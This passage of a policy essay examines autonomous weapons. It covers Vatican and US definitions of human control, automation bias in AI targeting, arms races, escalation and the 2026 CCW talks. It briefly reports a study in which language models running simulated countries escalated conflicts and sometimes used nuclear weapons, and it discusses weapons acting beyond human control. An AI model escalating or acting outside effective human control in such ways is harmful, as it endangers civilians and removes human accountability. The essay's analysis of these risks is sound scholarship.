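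The encyclical uses the phrase "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", which the Holy See repeated in WP.10. Leo does not define the adjectives in the quoted passage. Presumably control is effective if the person can change the outcome, self-aware if the person understands that lives depend on the decision, and responsible if the person will answer for it. The commander in the ambulance case might meet the last two conditions, but her control stopped being effective when the jamming began. The phrase also leaves open how long before an attack a person may make the decision.

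In its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, the Holy See also used a looser formula, calling for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". Unlike control, oversight suggests someone who watches and may step in rather than someone who directs. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar distinction between weapons with a human "in the loop", which roughly match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and those with a human "on the loop", which an operator supervises. By Balestrero's reasoning, supervision would not be enough, since a supervisor who does nothing lets the machine's selection stand.

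The United States refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed this version as the latest in March. American officials have said "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. The directive has firmer requirements for testing and for keeping attacks within the time and area the commander intended. The ambulance strike might satisfy the whole directive, since the munition stayed on its ten kilometres of road and attacked within its 20 minutes.

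A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed in June 2026 would write the American phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But a law can assign responsibility to officers without giving them more control, which is the unfairness Sparrow warned about.

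The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more specific. On 18 November 2026, during the Review Conference, it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has made such phrases concrete by proposing limits on the weapons themselves. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons should be used only against objects that are military by nature, within limits of time, area and scale, away from civilians, and with someone able to intervene. In August, the ICRC (2026) set out elements for a binding treaty.

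The ambulance strike would break these limits in at least two ways, because civilians used the road and nobody could intervene once the link failed. A military lawyer could have seen the first problem before launch and planned for the second, so the Red Cross rules are easier to apply than the Pope's adjectives or the American term "appropriate".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a philosophical definition of human control with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use who properly understands what the system can do and their own moral part in its use. In the ambulance case, tracking failed because the commander had every reason to spare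 ambulances and the munition did not respond to the presence of one. Tracing holds if she understood the error rate and the traffic, but it fails, at least as far as she is concerned, if she believed the munition never made mistakes.

A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone approving each strike, and better software would improve its tracking, so Balestrero could hardly accept the definition as sufficient. But the definition is useful to him because it also excludes some cases in which a person does approve every strike.

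### When approval becomes a formality

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, borrowing an example from earlier writers, note that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control. Software that recommends targets is not itself an autonomous weapon, but it can put people in roughly the same position.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. They described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, often only to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to check targets independently. If the officers'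 account is accurate, such a check would miss nearly every man the system had wrongly listed.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to defer to a machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). People in their study did a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Sparrow had a related worry about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. He thought it unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the shot if the computer is wrong.

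Deferring to a machine can also be comfortable. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) compares confidence scores and procedural checks to "a kind of moral car wash", through which leaders come to see violence as technically authorised and no longer their own. The chapter rejects a ban on military AI and calls for commanders to reassert their responsibility, but an officer with 20 seconds and no other evidence has little chance to do so.

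The officer who has 20 seconds to give approval formally complies with the rule that no machine should choose to take a life. The encyclical's wording is better because "effective" and "self-aware" would rule out that kind of approval. Leo's demand for clear responsibility also covers people who rely on a system's output. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not restrict this practice.

For approval to be a real decision, an army would have to give its officers evidence that does not come from the same software, the freedom to refuse, and enough time. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 100 in just over half an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would take almost 17 hours, and the army would lose most of the speed it bought the software for.

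## Would autonomous weapons make war likelier, and would a ban help?

Whether machines can make moral judgements does not depend on whether they cause more wars or fewer. But the Holy See also predicts that autonomous weapons will make governments more willing to fight, feed an arms race and let battles escalate beyond anyone's control, and evidence can count against these predictions. Most of the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which armies have used for more than 20 years, and it applies only partly to autonomous weapons.

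Many governments share the Holy See's fears. In a November 2025 resolution, a UN General Assembly committee listed these fears and added the risk that the weapons will reach "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" (quoted in Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). Silverman reported that the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned in August 2026 against weapons that "make it easier to wage war". These statements show what officials worry about but don't prove that they are right.

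### A lower threshold for war

Balestrero has said less than his colleagues about whether autonomous weapons make war likelier. Merlo reports, in paraphrase, that in March 2024 he warned against detachment from the human consequences of warfare. Such detachment has more to do with how people fight than with whether they start a war. Monsignor Pacho, the Vatican's undersecretary for multilateral affairs, addressed the question directly. In February 2026 he told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that when autonomous weapons replace soldiers "the burden of responsibility" disappears, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict", according to Crux. Pope Leo made the same claim in his encyclical that May, writing that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, "lowering the threshold for resorting to violence" (quoted in Albert, 2026, *A Catholic Security Scholar’s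 Case for Responsible Military AI*).

The usual reason for expecting autonomous weapons to make war likelier is political. A government that expects to lose 200 soldiers taking a port may decide the port isn't worth it. If it expects to lose 200 machines instead, it may attack, even though the port's defenders would still die.

This argument could also be made against body armour and field hospitals, which reduce soldiers' deaths too, yet nobody wants armies to give them up. Governments also sometimes fail to fight when they should. In 1994, none would risk enough troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Making war easier to start does harm if most of the additional wars are unjust, which depends largely on who has the autonomous weapons.

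In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether using drones increases public support for military force. They gave Americans descriptions of possible operations that differed in the means of attack, and found more support for force when it involved drones than when it involved ground troops. Randomly assigning the descriptions helps isolate the effect of the means of attack. But the responses measure opinions about hypothetical operations, and governments often go to war without consulting the public. The study also concerned piloted drones rather than autonomous weapons.

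In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), Walsh ran a survey experiment on autonomous weapons. People still held political and military leaders responsible when things went wrong, and they also blamed the designers and programmers. At least as far as voters' views go, this is some evidence against Pacho's claim that the burden of responsibility disappears.

Uncrewed weapons may also make a crisis easier to stop. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals faced the same crisis, except that some groups lost a drone and others a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. It may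 be easier both to send a machine into danger and to accept its loss, and this evidence can't show which effect would matter more over many crises.

The evidence on drone pilots is awkward for the Holy See's warning about detachment. In its statement on emerging technologies, the Holy See's New York mission repeated Pope Francis's view that remote control leads to an "even more cold and detached approach" to war. But in 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the health records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found no significant difference in mental health problems after adjusting for age, deployments and similar factors. A drone pilot may watch a man for days before killing him and then watch the aftermath. Nobody has to watch when the weapon is autonomous, so the warning probably fits autonomous weapons better than drones.

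### Rivals and armed groups

Balestrero has spoken plainly about arms races, but in speeches on other weapons. In September 2025 he told the parties to the cluster munitions treaty that accumulating weapons may bring a state the advantage it seeks but also "runs the risk of further fueling the arms race" (*Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*, 2025). In July 2024 he said that modernising and expanding nuclear arsenals was making deterrence "less stable", according to Pax Christi USA's *Holy See issues new statement at the second PrepCom* (2024). The Holy See mission in New York connected this concern to AI in October 2025, warning of "a new arms race" in military systems. By August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross considered a race towards greater autonomy "already well underway", as quoted in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

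The war in Ukraine shows how such a race works. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch doesn't need the link. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reported that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are field estimates, not trial results, but an army will copy the system if its enemy improves by anything like that much. Once jamming also cuts off the video a pilot needs to pick a target, the obvious next step is to let the drone pick, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

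Evidence from Ukraine gives some substance to Balestrero's 2024 complaint that battlefields are becoming "testing grounds". In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of drone footage, which developers could use to train AI. Laboratories have no comparable source of data, so weapons improve through use in war.

It is unclear how many fully autonomous attacks have taken place. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, describes autonomous weapons as already deployed in Ukraine. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls them "a battlefield reality" there. Some manufacturers claim that their drones have struck autonomously in current wars, but the ICRC told the expert group in 2024 that such claims were "extremely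 difficult to verify".

Armed drones provide a better record of how such weapons spread. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that acquired them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, while the United States sold to very few allies. Many buyers seem to have turned to China because of American restraint. This is evidence against one country limiting sales alone, but it supports an agreement that includes the main exporters.

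Armed groups may not need an exporter to get autonomous weapons. Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* mentions the fear that extremists will acquire AI weapons. A treaty can't stop a militia from loading targeting software onto a commercial drone, but it could stop armies from mass-producing better versions that militias might then buy or capture.

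### When algorithms fight each other

In WP.10, the Holy See warned that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could start an escalation that nobody can control, as Catholic Culture reported. Balestrero did not make this argument in his August 2024 speech.

A harmless case from 2011 shows how automated systems could escalate when they react to each other. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program kept its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other kept its price at 1.270589 times its rival's. Each rule worked well enough alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 with every round of updates. In ten days the more expensive copy went from $2.2 million to $23.7 million.

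Weapons could behave the same way. If two navies both programmed their patrols to send out two drones for every one they detected, the first drone would bring out two, those would bring out four, and the tenth response would involve 1,024. Engineers could find the problem in advance only if they knew the other navy's rule, which would be secret. Nobody has the authority to halt both navies, as a stock exchange can halt trading when programs drive prices down.

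Researchers have mostly studied this danger in games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a game in which East Asian countries had given many military tasks to autonomous systems. The speed of those systems caused escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that this is possible, but it can't show how often it would happen. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated in some way, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now badly out of date, and running a country's foreign policy is a different task from picking targets.

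The prohibition the Holy See most wants covers weapons that endanger people, so it would do little about this danger. Two fleets of uncrewed ships could still start a war by sinking each other. Any protection would have to come from rules for the autonomous weapons that remain legal, such as a requirement that a person approve every counterattack. The same problem applies to the argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war, because a government that sends machines against ships and tanks also risks fewer of its own soldiers.

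### Would rivals keep to a ban?

Craig Douglas Albert, a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, found the encyclical hard to reconcile with his work. In July 2026 he argued that the United States should "continue developing AI-enhanced military capabilities", with much stronger guardrails. He thinks democracies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war to protect the same dignity that Leo defends. He also doubts Leo's claim that "just war" theory, the traditional Catholic account of when war is permissible, is outdated.

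His position is most persuasive for a country under attack. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its drones face constant jamming. If Ukraine kept to a moratorium and Russia did not, Ukraine might lose inhabited towns.

Balestrero's speeches leave some room for the argument that a country may need autonomous weapons to defend itself. In September 2025 he called every country's commitment to its security "legitimate and necessary", but he added that the right to self-defence "is not absolute" and that states must limit their forces to what is "strictly necessary" for it. A Ukrainian general could say that autonomous drones are strictly necessary for Ukraine's defence. The Holy See could reply that some means are wrong even in self-defence, but it would then be relying on the argument about moral judgement rather than on consequences.

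A better reply to Albert is that guardrails have the same weakness as a ban. Human review slows attacks, so a democracy whose enemy has dropped it will be tempted to drop it too. Albert's guardrails would probably last only if rivals accepted similar ones, which gives him a reason to want some kind of treaty.

The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) states the main obstacle to a ban in its title. The fear is reasonable, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors either, yet armies have largely kept to it, probably partly because blinding lasers, unlike drones that steer themselves, were never very useful.

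States can also leave a treaty openly. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, moved to withdraw from the ban on anti-personnel mines. That June, Balestrero told the treaty's parties in another *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (2025) that the Holy See was "deeply concerned" about withdrawals and that respecting disarmament agreements "is not a form of weakness". The five governments evidently thought that, in their position, staying in the treaty would weaken them.

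Autonomy is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, and an engineer can install the autonomous version after the inspectors leave. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. They would then compute a hash from the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit the hash with an international body. The record would stay secret unless a strike looked suspicious. Inspectors could then ask for it and check it against the hash.

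This would expose a forged record, but an army could leave some attacks unrecorded, and showing that someone pressed a button doesn't prove that the person really decided anything. The scheme also covers only the use of weapons, while Balestrero's moratorium includes their development. Enforcing a moratorium on development would mean inspecting code in military laboratories, which no major power seems likely to allow.

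The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Amy Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers for *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020) and argued that drones can make a threat more believable, because a country can keep up a cheap fight for a long time. Wong and her colleagues concluded from their game that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own soldiers in danger looks more committed. Neither study examined a country that had given up autonomous weapons while its rival kept them, the case that worries Albert.

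### The November 2026 conference

By the autumn of 2026 most governments wanted some kind of rules. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules, although the expert group had just adopted a "significantly watered down" report. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries had proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, suggested 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiations in each of those years.

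About 100 countries went to the conference wanting binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). But Russia used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates talked informally. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that EU diplomats also named Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Ireland, Austria and Belgium had pushed for more but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

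Negotiators announced a deal on 21 November under which a group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. This goes a little further than the group's previous mandate, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But states have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). One diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", The News International reported.

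The Holy See had asked for much more. In 2025 its New York mission wanted a binding prohibition by 2026, but the earliest realistic date is now 2028. There is no moratorium either, so armies remain free to develop and use autonomous weapons while the experts write. The experts might leave out the ban on systems that target people, and under the consensus rule any government can block it.

Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, and got strong treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could commit many countries never to let a machine target a person. It would do much less about the arms race, since the countries racing hardest would probably stay out.
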